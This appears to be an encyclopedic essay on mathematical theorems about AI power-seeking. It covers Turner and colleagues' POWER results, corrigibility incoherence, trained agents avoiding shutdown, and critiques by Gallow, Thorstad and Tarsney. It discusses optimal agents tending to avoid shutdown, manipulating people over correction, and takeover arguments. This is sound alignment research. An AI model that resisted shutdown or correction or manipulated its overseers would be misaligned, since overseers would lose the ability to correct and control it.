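For example, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. A dead Pac-Man receives the same reward r at every step. After the first step, these rewards add up to γr/(1 − γ), so the formula gives r, which averages 1/2. At the junction, he can go to the better of the two fruits and stay there. The larger of two draws averages 2/3, so the junction has POWER 2/3. With ten fruits within reach, its POWER would be 10/11.

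In one of the paper's examples, the agent can either stay in a state or move back and forth between that state and a neighbour. This state has POWER (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1. This is less than 2/3 because the agent can collect the neighbour's reward only every other step.

An action seeks more power than another if the states it leads to have at least as much POWER on average. By this definition, going right seeks power. But POWER depends on D. If D always rewards being dead and nothing else, death has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore count over orbits again, this time relabelling the distribution. If one state's options include a copy of another's, then in every orbit at least as many distributions give the first state more POWER than the second as give it less.

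POWER measures an agent's ability to achieve its own goals, not its power over people. Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER tends to disempower other agents.

### The theorem of 2021

Their main theorem concerns agents that maximise long-run average reward per step, so delays don't matter. Each policy yields a *recurrent state distribution*, the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Staying in one state for ever is a sure option because that state has probability 1, while alternating between two states gives each probability 1/2.

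Let A and B be two sets of these distributions. Theorem 6.13 requires that

- B contains a copy of A
- any other option on the menu that is strictly best for some reward function puts no probability on a state that occurs in A or B.

Then, in every orbit of distributions over reward functions, at least as many distributions make B more likely than A to contain an optimal option as make B less likely. A single known reward function is a special case.

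The second condition serves the same purpose as the 2022 theorem's requirement that the swap map the menu to itself. The earlier menu has a sure ghost, a sure cherry, and a lottery that gives the cherry with probability 90% and the apple with probability 10%. If B contains only the sure cherry, the lottery violates the condition because it can also give the cherry, and the majority for B fails. If B also contains the lottery, the condition holds, and the count on the orbit of (10, 5, 0) is three against three. Swapping ghost and cherry still changes the menu, so the 2022 theorem doesn't apply. The 2021 theorem does, because adding an option to B can't make a maximiser less likely to choose from B.

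A corollary applies this to a single state in which the agent could stay for ever. If there is at least one other such state, optimal agents tend not to end up in the first, though they may pass through it. For example, a robot that could idle at the centre of a room tends not to stay at that particular spot, but it may well cross it. If the agent can never leave a state, however, it can avoid ending up there only by never entering it. Game designers and engineers often represent death or shutdown by such a state, so Turner and colleagues conclude that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown.

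The theorem covers where agents tend to end up, not which actions they take on the way. Turner and colleagues give an environment in which seeking POWER is not optimal under most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few very good results can raise it without making the action best in most cases. But when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run options, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action that leads to the larger set tends both to be optimal and to seek POWER.

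How often environments have the necessary symmetry is an empirical question. Three similar rooms can provide copies, because the agent can do the same things in each, but irregular randomness can destroy these copies. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* covers only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* objects that results relying on substantial assumptions about goals or environments give only limited support to a general claim about seeking power.

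### Random outcomes and random moves

A player who picks a final outcome at random doesn't behave like one who moves at random. In the maze with the junction, the first player dies with probability 1/3, while the second goes left half the time and so dies with probability 1/2. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

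The gap widens as survival requires more correct moves. Suppose the player must pass three junctions, each with one exit to a different ghost and one safe exit, to reach a room with ten fruits. There are 13 final outcomes, so a player who picks one at random survives with probability 10/13, while a player who picks exits at random survives with probability 1/8.

The theorem covers a player who chooses uniformly among outcomes, because that rule depends only on expected utilities. It doesn't cover a player who chooses uniformly among moves, even though neither player uses the utilities, because an outcome's probability then depends on how many turns lead to it. Even if all 13 outcomes have equal utility, choosing uniformly among moves gives the first ghost probability 1/2 and each fruit 1/80.

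### Preferences instead of utilities

Turner has argued that the majorities also hold for preference orderings that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. To relabel an ordering, we rank any two lotteries as the original ordering ranks their relabelled versions. If u represents the original ordering, a relabelled version of u represents the new one, so every ordering in the orbit has a utility vector in the orbit of u.

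Two different vectors in an orbit never represent the same ordering. If they did, one would equal the other multiplied by a positive factor, plus a constant. But both contain the same numbers, so the factor must be 1 and the constant 0, which would make the vectors identical. The orbit of vectors therefore matches the orbit of orderings one to one. Since four of the six arrangements of (10, 5, 0) give a fruit the highest utility, four of the six corresponding orderings rank a fruit first.

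This extends to rules that use only the ranking of options, such as minimising and quantilising from a uniform base. It doesn't cover Boltzmann choice, because a ranking doesn't determine the scale of the utilities.

Turner concludes that coherent preferences are evidence that an agent prefers to stay alive and keep its options open. That conclusion requires some view of how likely the orderings are, which the count doesn't provide. It also depends on what the preferences are about.

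### Whole histories as outcomes

Suppose the outcomes are complete records of what an agent did and observed, instead of final states. Pac-Man presses one of two buttons at each of three steps, the game is deterministic, and pressing "left" first kills him. The buttons do nothing after his death, but the record still includes which ones he pressed. There are eight possible records, and he dies in four of them.

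Swapping "left" and "right" at the first step, while keeping the later presses the same, turns the four deaths into the four survivals. Each set contains one copy of the other, so any EU-determined rule favours them equally often in every orbit. The same holds for any number of steps, as long as the agent always has the same number of buttons. With ten steps, there are 512 records of death and 512 of survival. Turner concludes that a generic utility function over such histories creates no tendency to stay alive.

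The majority can return if the record contains only what the agent *observes*. Death then produces one record, because the screen no longer changes. If the screens differ for each way of surviving, survival produces four records, and the factor is 4.

If histories include the agent's actions, many of the utility functions the theorem counts depend on which buttons a player presses after dying, when the buttons do nothing. Any sequence of presses is best under some of these functions, so if we know only that an agent maximises some utility over complete histories, we can infer nothing about how it will act.

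### Can an agent with fixed goals accept correction?

The choice between final states and histories also matters for *corrigibility*. An agent is corrigible if it is willing to let people change its policy or shut it down and has no incentive to manipulate them. *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent*, which Turner posted under the name TurnTrout, examines a small example. He also published the post under the more exact title *A Certain Formalization of Corrigibility Is VNM-Incoherent*.

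The agent starts in the hall, acts for ten steps and receives a reward that depends on whether it finishes in the hall, the kitchen or the study. If its first action disables correction, it can move freely and finish in any room. Otherwise, people replace its policy with one that goes to the kitchen. The agent is *weakly* corrigible if at least one of its optimal policies leaves correction enabled, and *strictly* corrigible if all of them do.

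Suppose first that the reward depends only on the room. Disabling correction is then never worse than accepting it, because the agent can still go to the kitchen afterwards. So the agent is never strictly corrigible. With three different rewards, it is weakly corrigible in two of the six arrangements, the ones where the kitchen is best.

We would also like the agent to accept correction to whichever room people choose. We can add two more versions of the example, one in which the new policy goes to the hall and one in which it goes to the study. For the agent to be weakly corrigible in all three versions, each room must be at least as good as the others. The rewards must therefore all be equal, so the agent doesn't care where it ends up.

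If the reward can also depend on whether the agent was corrected, strict corrigibility becomes possible. The original version then has four possible results: the kitchen after correction, or any of the three rooms without it. If the four rewards are all different, the kitchen after correction is best in a quarter of their arrangements. A designer can make the agent strictly corrigible in all three versions by giving every corrected result a higher reward than every uncorrected one. But this gives the agent a reason to manipulate people into correcting it, if it can, when they would normally leave it alone.

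The argument therefore excludes a narrow class of solutions. No single fixed utility function over the final rooms can make the agent strictly corrigible, and only a constant one can make the agent weakly corrigible to all three new policies. In the comments on his post, TurnTrout says he has shown this only for this particular decision process. He also assumes that people's correction doesn't depend on the state of the world, so the agent can't influence which new policy they choose.

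A utility function over histories can do better by assigning 0 to every history in which the agent disables correction, and a positive reward for the final state to all others. TurnTrout says this "mostly solves" the example, but he finds it hacky because it rules out the bad action by hand, and manipulation can still be one of the optimal policies.

Another approach lets the reward depend on how the environment works. *Attainable utility preservation*, Turner's earlier proposal, penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve various goals, relative to doing nothing. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, preventing the shutdown greatly changes what the agent can do, so the penalty is large. Turner thinks this works only in a fairly narrow range of situations. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) claims to turn nearly any goal into one that leads the agent to accept updates, without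 loss of performance. It uses predictions of the reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without giving anything up. This claim doesn't contradict Turner's result, which concerns a fixed goal over final states.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli analyse *Montezuma's Revenge* to show how their results might apply to learning agents. In this Atari game, a player explores a temple and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game is hard for learning programs because points are rare. They reason about what various choosers would do in the game, but don't train any agents.

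The player's first action can be up, down, left, right or jump. Let A contain only "down" and B contain the other four. If each action has its own reward and the agent takes the one with the highest reward, B contains four copies of A, so the factor is 4.

Turner and Tadepalli derive the same factor for an agent that has to learn the five rewards. In each of 100 trials, the agent tries one of the other actions with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently thinks best. Each action's reward is fixed, so one trial is enough to learn it. The probability that the agent never tries the best action is at most (1 − ε/4)^100, which is about 8% if ε = 0.1.

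The proof allows any initial estimates of the rewards, but its symmetry argument requires them to be equal. Suppose that two actions have reward 1 and three have reward 0, and that the agent initially expects 1 from "down" and 0 from everything else. With ε = 0.1, if "down" is one of the two good actions, the agent has an 8% chance of never finding the other, so it chooses "down" with probability about 0.54 even if it splits ties equally. "Down" is good in four of the ten possible arrangements of the rewards, so the count is only six against four, and the factor of 4 does not hold.

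A tendency over actions can be the reverse of a tendency over outcomes. Suppose every first action except "down" leads to death. An agent that chooses by the rewards of actions still tends to avoid "down", and so tends to die, whereas an agent that chooses by final outcomes tends to go down, because that keeps many more outcomes reachable. Turner and Tadepalli regard tendencies over actions as less worrying, but also less useful in practice.

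Next, Turner and Tadepalli let the reward depend on the screen that the player sees after 1,000 steps. A is the set of screens he can see if he is still in the first room, and B is the set of screens that require leaving it. The game isn't random, so a planner can reach any of these screens for certain. For an agent that maximises this reward, the factor is the number of screens in B divided by the number in A, rounded down to a whole number. If A had 100 screens and B had 100,050, the factor would be 1,000. They don't count the screens, but they expect many more in B, because there are more rooms, scores and combinations of items to display outside the first room. The factor depends on treating each different screen as a separate outcome.

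### Keys, swords and exploration

Unlike a planner that knows the whole game, a learning agent has to discover the best screen. Turner and Tadepalli therefore consider agents that receive a fixed reward for each item they hold at the end. The reward is determined by the weights we give the four kinds of item.

Suppose an agent can explore the first room and three rooms to its right. In the first room, it can end with nothing or with a key. By exploring further, it can also end with a sword, or with both a sword and a key. Each of these four outcomes has a different positive weight. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if the agent stays in the first room, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, and that swapping these two weights then makes the agent go for the sword.

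However, the exchange is unnecessary for an agent that finds the best result on their list of possible results. A sword and a key together are always worth more than a key alone, so this agent leaves the room whatever the weights are. The exchange matters for a learner that can get either item but never both. This learner stays in the room in 12 of the 24 arrangements of the weights and leaves in the other 12, which gives a factor of 1.

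A learner that never leaves the first room can't be redirected in this way. Turner and Tadepalli's example is DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015. If DQN never reaches the other rooms in training, the rewards there can't affect what it learns, so it stays in the first room under all 24 arrangements. Its choice is as fixed as that of the rule that always chooses the ghost, but the cause is a lack of exploration. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm designed to explore thoroughly, to be much easier to redirect.

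### A criterion for training

This suggests a criterion we can apply without knowing how the trained agent makes decisions. A training process takes a reward function θ and produces a policy, usually with some randomness. Let P(X | θ) be the probability that the resulting agent's course of action lies in the set X. As with a choice rule, training is retargetable from A to B if a single relabelling turns *every* reward function that favours A into one that favours B. At least as many reward functions in each orbit then favour B as favour A. Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability a property of the training process and power-seeking a property of the policy it produces.

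They describe a simple test for the game. The tester first rewards only the initial state, so that a reasonable learner stays there. The tester then swaps this reward with the final state's, trains the agent again, and sees whether it completes the game. If it doesn't, this swap fails the criterion. If it does, the test has covered only one reward function, and the criterion requires success at every one that favours A.

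For a fuller test, a researcher could cover a whole orbit by training agents under all 24 arrangements of four different item weights. Repeating each training run several times would give estimates of the probabilities, and the researcher could then count how many arrangements favour leaving the room and how many favour staying. This would measure the majority directly, even if no single relabelling worked throughout. It would still provide little evidence about other orbits, where the weights have different sizes.

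Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that, under mild conditions, a procedure that approaches a rule with an orbit majority has that majority after some finite time. Ties are one obstacle. The satisficer with threshold 3 favours the fruits at two vectors on the orbit of (10, 5, 0) and is indifferent at four. A procedure that approaches this rule while always giving the ghost slightly too much probability would favour the ghost at the four tied vectors, however close it came to the rule. If there are no ties, the conjecture holds for any single orbit, because the procedure eventually agrees with the rule on each of the finitely many comparisons, but the time required may differ between orbits.

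Turner and Tadepalli speculated in 2022 that training highly capable agents would produce power-seeking under most reward functions, because they expected better algorithms to be easier to redirect. The conclusion also requires that the rewards can lead the agent to the larger set.

### Goals that fit the training

Designers don't choose reward functions at random, and training rules out many goals. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) ask whether trained agents still tend to seek power. They define the *training-compatible goal set* as all the reward functions under which the trained agent's action was optimal in every state it visited during training. They assume that the agent learns a reward function drawn at random from this set.

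Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the coin is always at the end of the level during training. The agent's behavior in training fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end. If someone later moves the coin, an agent with the goal of reaching the end runs past it.

Suppose the trained agent is in a new state where it can either shut down or continue, and it can't get from there to any state it saw in training. The training data then don't constrain the rewards of the states it can reach, so we can swap those rewards without leaving the goal set.

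Suppose an agent receives reward s once if it shuts down, and reward r each time it visits some other state. Let v be the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted. If shutdown is optimal, s is at least v × r. So when v is above 1 and rewards aren't negative, s is greater than r, unless both are 0. If we swap the two rewards, repeated visits are worth v × s and shutdown is worth only r, so the agent continues.

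For example, if the agent reaches the state at the third step and stays there, v = γ²/(1 − γ). This is 8.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.5 at γ = 0.5, and it exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.618. If n states meet the condition, the factor is n, and the agent avoids shutdown for at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in each orbit, which is 90% for nine states.

The proof requires nonnegative rewards. Suppose shutdown has reward −5, the other state has reward −1, and v = 8.1. Continuing yields 8.1 × (−1) = −8.1, so shutdown is better. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown yields −1 and continuing yields 8.1 × (−5) = −40.5, so shutdown is still better.

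A more serious difficulty is how the goal extends to new states. The theorem lets every unseen state have its own reward, unrelated to anything in training. But "reach the coin" and "reach the end" apply to unseen levels too, because they depend on features the agent has already met. If the agent learns goals of this kind, exchanging the rewards of two unseen states may give a goal that training would never produce. Krakovna and Kramar list the random choice of a goal among the simplifying assumptions they would like others to relax. They prove their result for an idealised agent and don't test it on a trained one.

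### Reward may not be the agent's goal

Krakovna and Kramar allow the learned goal to differ from the training reward, but they still assume that a reward function can describe that goal. Turner has since warned against treating reward functions as specifications of an agent's goals, as he did in his earlier work. In many training methods, reward acts more like a learning rate that varies between data points.

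In a simple *policy-gradient* method, for instance, the agent takes an action a in state s, and training then changes the policy's parameters by

learning rate × reward × the gradient of log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action. A positive reward makes the action more likely in future, and doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the learning rate for that step. Nothing in the formula makes the agent represent reward or try to obtain it. As Turner and Tadepalli note, such an agent needn't pursue reward in situations unlike those it met in training.

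This also explains why exchanging two rewards may have no effect. Suppose an untrained agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of leaving the first room in each episode, and nothing in the room makes leaving more likely. In a training run of a million episodes, it has about a 0.1% chance of ever leaving. In the other 99.9% of runs, the reward outside the room never enters the formula, so raising it changes nothing.

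Training an agent with a reward function isn't enough for the 2021 theorem to apply to it, because the theorem assumes that the agent's policy is optimal for that function. The training criterion doesn't need this assumption. It depends only on whether exchanging rewards during training changes the resulting behaviour in the required way, which a researcher can check without knowing what, if anything, the agent wants.

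## Does a majority of relabellings make a choice likely?

Suppose we know that Pac-Man values the three outcomes at 10, 5 and 0, but not which value belongs to which outcome. If he maximises, he ends with a fruit in four of the six arrangements. The probability of a fruit is then 2/3 if the arrangements are equally likely, but the count is no reason to think they are.

### From counts to probabilities

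Suppose we draw the utility vector from a permutation-invariant distribution D (*invariant* for short), so that relabelling a set of vectors never changes its probability. Let S_A be the set of vectors at which a rule favours A, and S_B the set at which it favours B. In the proof of theorem A.13, each of the swaps φ₁, …, φ_n turns every vector in S_A into one in S_B, and no two swaps produce the same vector. The sets φ₁S_A, …, φ_nS_A are therefore separate parts of S_B, and each has the same probability as S_A:

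D(S_B) ≥ D(φ₁S_A) + … + D(φ_nS_A) = n × D(S_A).

The rule therefore favours B at least n times as often as it favours A, so it favours A with probability at most 1/(n + 1). Drawing each utility independently from the same distribution makes D invariant. Shuffling 10, 5 and 0 at random also makes D invariant, even though the first two utilities then determine the third.

A rule can choose from a set without favouring it. The satisficer with threshold 3 never favours the ghost on the orbit of (10, 5, 0), but because of ties he still takes it with probability 1/3 if all six vectors are equally likely. The probability of choosing from X is the average of p(X | C, u) over D. If D is invariant and the rule is jointly invariant, this average is the same for A and each of its copies. When the copies don't overlap, the average for B is at least the sum of theirs, which is n times the average for A.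 The probability of choosing from A is therefore at most 1/(n + 1).

Without invariance, the conclusion can fail. Let D give (10, 5, 0) probability 0.9 and each of the other five arrangements probability 0.02. The maximiser then takes the ghost with probability 0.92, although he takes a fruit under four of the six arrangements.

A milder imbalance may be harmless. Suppose no vector in an orbit is more than c times as likely as any other. If k vectors favour A, at least nk favour B, so the rule favours B at least n/c times as often as A. B is therefore still favoured more often if c is below n. In the example with 2 final states after death and 51 after survival, n is 25, so any c below 25 is small enough. But a designer who wants one particular task done might easily make some arrangements thousands of times more likely than others.

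Turner and Tadepalli's result for orbits of distributions also covers lopsided distributions. The distribution above has an orbit of six, each with 90% of the weight on a different arrangement. The maximiser takes the ghost with probability 0.92 under two of them and 0.04 under the other four. So even among lopsided distributions, most favour the fruits, and the result applies to a chooser whose utilities vary from one occasion to the next.

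However, this version counts distributions as the original counts vectors, and we can't learn from it which of the six describes our Pac-Man. If we assign probabilities to the six distributions, we again have a single distribution over vectors, which may be lopsided. An invariant distribution is the special case whose orbit has only one member. The count for that orbit shows that B is at least as likely as A, but we need the argument above to get the factor n.

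### Majorities that run in a circle

If B is more likely than A, and C is more likely than B, then C is more likely than A. A forum user called paulom pointed out that orbit majorities are not transitive in this way. In paulom's example, each row stands for a set of options, each column for a member of an orbit, and each entry for the value a function gives that set.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
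|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Row 1 is higher than row 2 in columns 2 and 3, row 2 is higher than row 3 in columns 1 and 3, and row 3 is higher than row 1 in columns 1 and 2. The majorities therefore form a cycle, each with factor 2, as in Condorcet's voting paradox, where majorities of voters can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

paulom also claimed that the table is unchanged when we relabel rows and columns together, and guessed that an EU-determined function could produce it. The claim is true only for some relabellings. If we move 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, every entry lands on an equal one. But if we exchange 1 and 2, the entry in row 1, column 2 moves to row 2, column 1, and these entries are 2 and 3. The table shows that orbit majorities needn't be transitive, but it lacks full joint invariance, so it doesn't give us an EU-determined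 rule.

We can construct one from it. If we replace 1, 2 and 3 by 0, 0.4 and 0.6, the rows become lotteries over ghost, cherry and apple:

- P = (0, 0.4, 0.6)
- Q = (0.6, 0, 0.4)
- R = (0.4, 0.6, 0)

The columns become the three utility vectors in the orbit of (1, 0, 0), each of which gives one outcome utility 1 and the others 0. The menu consists of all six lotteries that have the probabilities 0.6, 0.4 and 0 in some order, so every relabelling maps the menu to itself. A Boltzmann chooser favours P over Q at two of the three vectors, Q over R at two, and R over P at two.

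On the orbit of (1, 1, 0), these three majorities reverse, so Boltzmann choice doesn't have them in every orbit. But another rule, which also depends only on expected utilities, follows Boltzmann choice when the menu's expected utilities are 0.6, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0, and picks uniformly at random otherwise. Only the orbit of (1, 0, 0) gives those six values, so all the options tie in every other orbit. The circle of majorities, each with factor 2, therefore holds in every orbit under this rule, and paulom's guess was right.

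Orbit majorities aren't transitive, even under ordinary Boltzmann choice. Let S = (0.6, 0.4, 0). Exchanging ghost and apple turns P into S, and exchanging cherry and apple turns S into Q. By theorem A.13, the rule has an orbit majority with factor 1 for S over P and for Q over S. The theorem doesn't cover Q over P, because it applies to a single swap and turning P into Q takes two. The rule has no such majority for Q over P, because on the orbit of (1, 0, 0) it favours P at two vectors and Q at only one.

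### Adding up over the orbit

paulom's repair is to add up the values instead of counting wins. B then beats A with factor n if, in every orbit,

the sum of f(B | u′) ≥ n × the sum of f(A | u′),

where both sums run over the orbit. Since this compares one total with another, it can't run in a circle. The factors also multiply: if B beats A with factor n and C beats B with factor m, then C beats A with factor nm. (paulom's own definition omits vectors at which A and B tie. It still rules out circles, but the factors no longer multiply.) In the table, every row adds up to 6, so the three rows are equal.

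For this repair, paulom needs a stronger form of retargetability: if A is ahead of B at u, then B is ahead of A by at least as much at the relabelled vector. The chain of inequalities in the proof for one copy shows that EU-determined choice rules meet this condition whenever a swap maps the menu to itself and turns A into part of B.

With joint invariance, the relabellings need not be swaps. If a relabelling φ maps the menu to itself, A and φA have the same total probability over the orbit, because relabelling only changes the order in which we add the terms. So if B contains n copies of A that don't overlap, B's total is at least n times A's, even if making one copy disturbs another. In an earlier example with six lotteries, two copies disturbed each other, and the rule favoured A at three vectors and B at three. But A's probabilities over that orbit add up to 1 and B's add up to 2, so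 B's total is still twice A's.

Adding up the values has a drawback for functions that aren't probabilities. Squaring every value of a positive function leaves the counts unchanged but can change which total is larger, so the totals mean little unless the sizes of the values are meaningful.

If all the vectors in an orbit are equally likely, the average choice probability is the total divided by the number of vectors. In *Natural Abstraction* (2023), paulom uses such sums to study what agents with different utilities would want to keep if they could keep only some of the information. According to paulom, comparing sums over orbits gives exactly the preferences shared by every invariant distribution.

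For choice rules, a comparison that holds in every orbit also holds on average under any invariant distribution, because such a distribution may give some orbits more weight than others but weights the vectors within each orbit equally. Conversely, a comparison that holds for all invariant distributions must hold in each orbit, because drawing uniformly from a single orbit is itself an invariant distribution.

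paulom also allows smaller groups of relabellings, where a group contains the inverse of each member and the result of applying any two in turn. Suppose we think the ghost and the cherry are interchangeable, but we know that the apple is worth 100. The distribution is then invariant under exchanging ghost and cherry, though not under other exchanges. On the menu of three sure options, any EU-determined rule is therefore equally likely to choose the ghost and the cherry. A smaller group asks less of the distribution, but it usually provides fewer copies. In this example B contains only one copy of A that the group can produce, so the factor falls from 2 to 1. Which exchanges are reasonable also depends on how we divide the outcomes in the first place.

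### Gallow: random desires and three biases

Philosophers have used similar distributions to test a claim by Nick Bostrom. He argues that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, but that most such goals would give it reason to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources. He takes this as a reason to think that creating a superintelligent machine would by default end in existential catastrophe. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), Gallow examines the claim using an imaginary superintelligence called Sia. He thinks it is fair to object that training would make some desires more likely than others, but for the sake of argument he draws her desires at random.

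Sia's desires assign a number to each world, meaning each way things might turn out. Gallow makes three main assumptions about these numbers:

- They all have the same expected value.
- Each is as likely to be a given amount above that value as below it.
- They are independent of one another.

The utilities may still vary by different amounts, so their distribution needn't be invariant under relabelling. Suppose Pac-Man's utilities are normally distributed around 0, with a standard deviation of 10 for the ghost and 1 for each fruit. He then takes the ghost about 48% of the time instead of a third, because the ghost is usually either much better or much worse than the fruits.

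Gallow proves from these assumptions that any two options with different expected consequences are equally likely to be the better one. We can see this by reflecting every desire around the common expected value, so that a desire 3 above that value becomes 3 below it. The reflected desires are just as likely as the original ones, and they reverse every comparison. This argument works even for P and Q, which no single swap connects.

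With three or more options, the probabilities of being best can differ. Gallow assumes that each of Sia's worlds includes her choice, so no two options can lead to the same world. He then proves that each of n options is best with probability at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25% for three options. In the Pac-Man example with unequal spreads, each fruit has about a 26% chance of being best.

His first bias is towards options that leave less to chance. Suppose all the desires follow the same normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The expected utility of option x then has standard deviation

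σ × √(x₁² + … + x_d²).

The standard deviation of an option's expected utility is σ for a sure outcome and about 0.71σ for a fair coin flip between two worlds. Spreading probability over several worlds averages their utilities, so extreme expected utilities become rarer. If Sia can choose one sure world or either of two coin flips between other worlds, the sure world is best with probability 36.6% and each flip with probability 31.7%. The sure world is also more likely than either flip to be the worst option.

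The second bias is towards Sia keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and later choose between a and b, or change them in a way that will make her choose a. Even if she cares about whether she changes, changing leads to only one world, while keeping her desires lets her pick the better of two. If the values of these three worlds come from the same continuous distribution, she keeps her desires with probability 2/3.

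The third bias is towards options that allow more choices later. If Sia can take the first of ten prizes now or wait for one of the other nine, the same reasoning gives waiting a probability of 9/10. Gallow finds this bias both in agents who commit to a plan at the start and in those who predict what they will later want to do.

Gallow argues that none of these biases amounts to a general drive to survive or acquire power. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, which kills her with probability 1/6 and otherwise lets her choose between two final results. If the values of all four outcomes follow the same normal distribution, she plays about 65% of the time. The bias towards later choices can therefore make her risk her life. Gallow also notes that a world without humans might offer Sia fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions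 on her. He concludes that the three biases at best weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe.

The best reply is that Sia's desires are unusually sensitive to how she gets a result. Suppose an agent cares only about what happens in the end, and could do nothing while alive with the same result as if it were dead. Survival then gives it every lottery that death would, and often more. Christian Tarsney makes this argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* and acknowledges that it involves some idealisation. Gallow answers that a real agent may care how a result comes about. An agent that wants to calculate digits of π, for example, may not want to interrupt its calculations to acquire more resources. Tarsney responds that if we know nothing about the agent's tastes, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it. Such tastes would make power-seeking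 harder to predict, but they wouldn't obviously make agents more likely to avoid power than to seek it.

Other critics dispute the second bias. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that an agent that abandons a goal doesn't, by doing so, fail to take the means to any goal it has. One reader called this a debate over words, saying that what matters is whether an agent cares about something as Gandhi cared about avoiding murder. Gallow's calculation isn't affected if, as he assumes, Sia evaluates the change by the desires she has when she makes the decision. To reject the calculation, one has to deny that instrumental rationality requires her to maximise expected utility by those desires.

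### Thorstad: from wanting power to catastrophe

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) examines the argument that AI systems will seek power and thereby disempower humanity. Thorstad separates three claims that defenders of the argument often conflate: that power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, that a wide range of agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. The argument needs the third claim, and he holds that the mathematical theorems don't adequately support it.

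He raises five objections to the theorems, though not every theorem faces all of them:

- They often prove something other than the third claim, such as that agents tend to keep their options open.
- They describe agents that are clever enough to overpower humanity but have the simple psychology of a reinforcement learner.
- They assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents.
- They don't show that the dangers would survive simple technical fixes.
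- They consider agents with little moral understanding or motivation.

The third objection concerns the step from counts to probabilities. Thorstad asks what is likely given the choices designers will actually make, not what would happen if they used no judgement. His example is a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent moves resources between regions of a universe and values some regions more than others. If the agent gives the region with humans little weight, it strips that region to improve others. But a designer could give that region a high weight, and the agent would then move resources into it. Swapping the weights of two regions reverses the result, but this doesn't make the two arrangements equally likely.

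Thorstad also cites Gallow's results as evidence that we can't expect strong conclusions if we assume almost nothing about the designers. He argues that Turner and colleagues' 2021 theorem faces many of the same objections.

A defender can reply that the theorems describe a default which designers have to overcome. In Tarsney's version of this argument, if most goals lead to power-seeking, and it is hard to check an agent's goals before releasing it, then we shouldn't be extremely confident that a new agent won't seek power. The argument doesn't assume that designers choose goals at random, but it does assume that checking is hard, which no symmetry theorem shows. Thorstad accepts that one could argue for this, and insists only that someone has to make the argument.

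His objection about simple psychology has less force against the 2022 theorem, which doesn't assume that the agent learns by reinforcement or chooses optimally. But the theorem's generality doesn't answer his third claim, because a maximiser who prefers survival by a tiny margin still counts the same as one who would sacrifice everything for it.

In a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) extends the criticism to an informal argument from misalignment. Among the formal results, he again concentrates on the theorem of Turner and colleagues. He concludes that neither the formal nor the informal kind of argument establishes a strong enough claim. Sharadin (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal. He argues that accepting either of two accounts of promotion undermines support for the worrying conclusions.

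### Tarsney: when can we rank options by power?

Tarsney reads Gallow and Thorstad as showing that the claim that agents tend to seek power lacks support, not that it is false, and he tries to provide some support. His agents maximise expected utility, and their utilities come from an unknown distribution that is invariant under relabelling, rules out no region of possible utilities, and gives probability 0 to utilities that are all equal. An agent's power in a situation is the set of lotteries it can bring about from there.

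If one situation offers every lottery that another offers, plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the first situation's set of lotteries extends beyond the second's in every direction, the agent is certain to choose the first, even if doing so carries a small enough risk of a bad outcome. These results don't require symmetry, because having more lotteries available never lowers the best expected utility.

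Symmetry does matter for Tarsney's claim that a random agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or its relabelled copy, which holds if a swap produces the copy but can fail for other relabellings. Compare the lotteries (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) and (1/6, 1/2, 1/3), and suppose that one outcome, chosen at random, has utility 1 and the other two have utility 0. The first lottery is better only if the first outcome is the valuable one, which has probability 1/3. This distribution excludes most utility vectors, but giving the others a small total probability would change that figure only slightly.

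In the June 2025 version, the error affects two of Tarsney's four notions of power. The first counts a situation as at least as powerful as another if its set contains a relabelled copy of the other's set. The second requires the copy to lie strictly inside the containing set. If we enlarge (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) very slightly in every direction, the resulting set meets this stricter condition too, but it still wins only about a third of the time. Restricting both definitions to copies made by swaps removes the problem.

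Tarsney's main negative result doesn't depend on these claims. He shows that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. With three outcomes, his example offers the following choice:

- Rule out any one outcome and get each of the other two with probability 1/2.
- Pick any one outcome and get it with probability 3/5, and each of the others with probability 1/5.

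An agent with utilities 1, 1 and 0 prefers to rule out the bad outcome, which gives expected utility 1 instead of 4/5. An agent with utilities 1, 0 and 0 prefers to make the good outcome more likely, which gives 3/5 instead of 1/2. Relabelling the utilities changes neither preference, so we can't use symmetry to work out which choice is more common. That depends on whether most agents have two good outcomes or only one.

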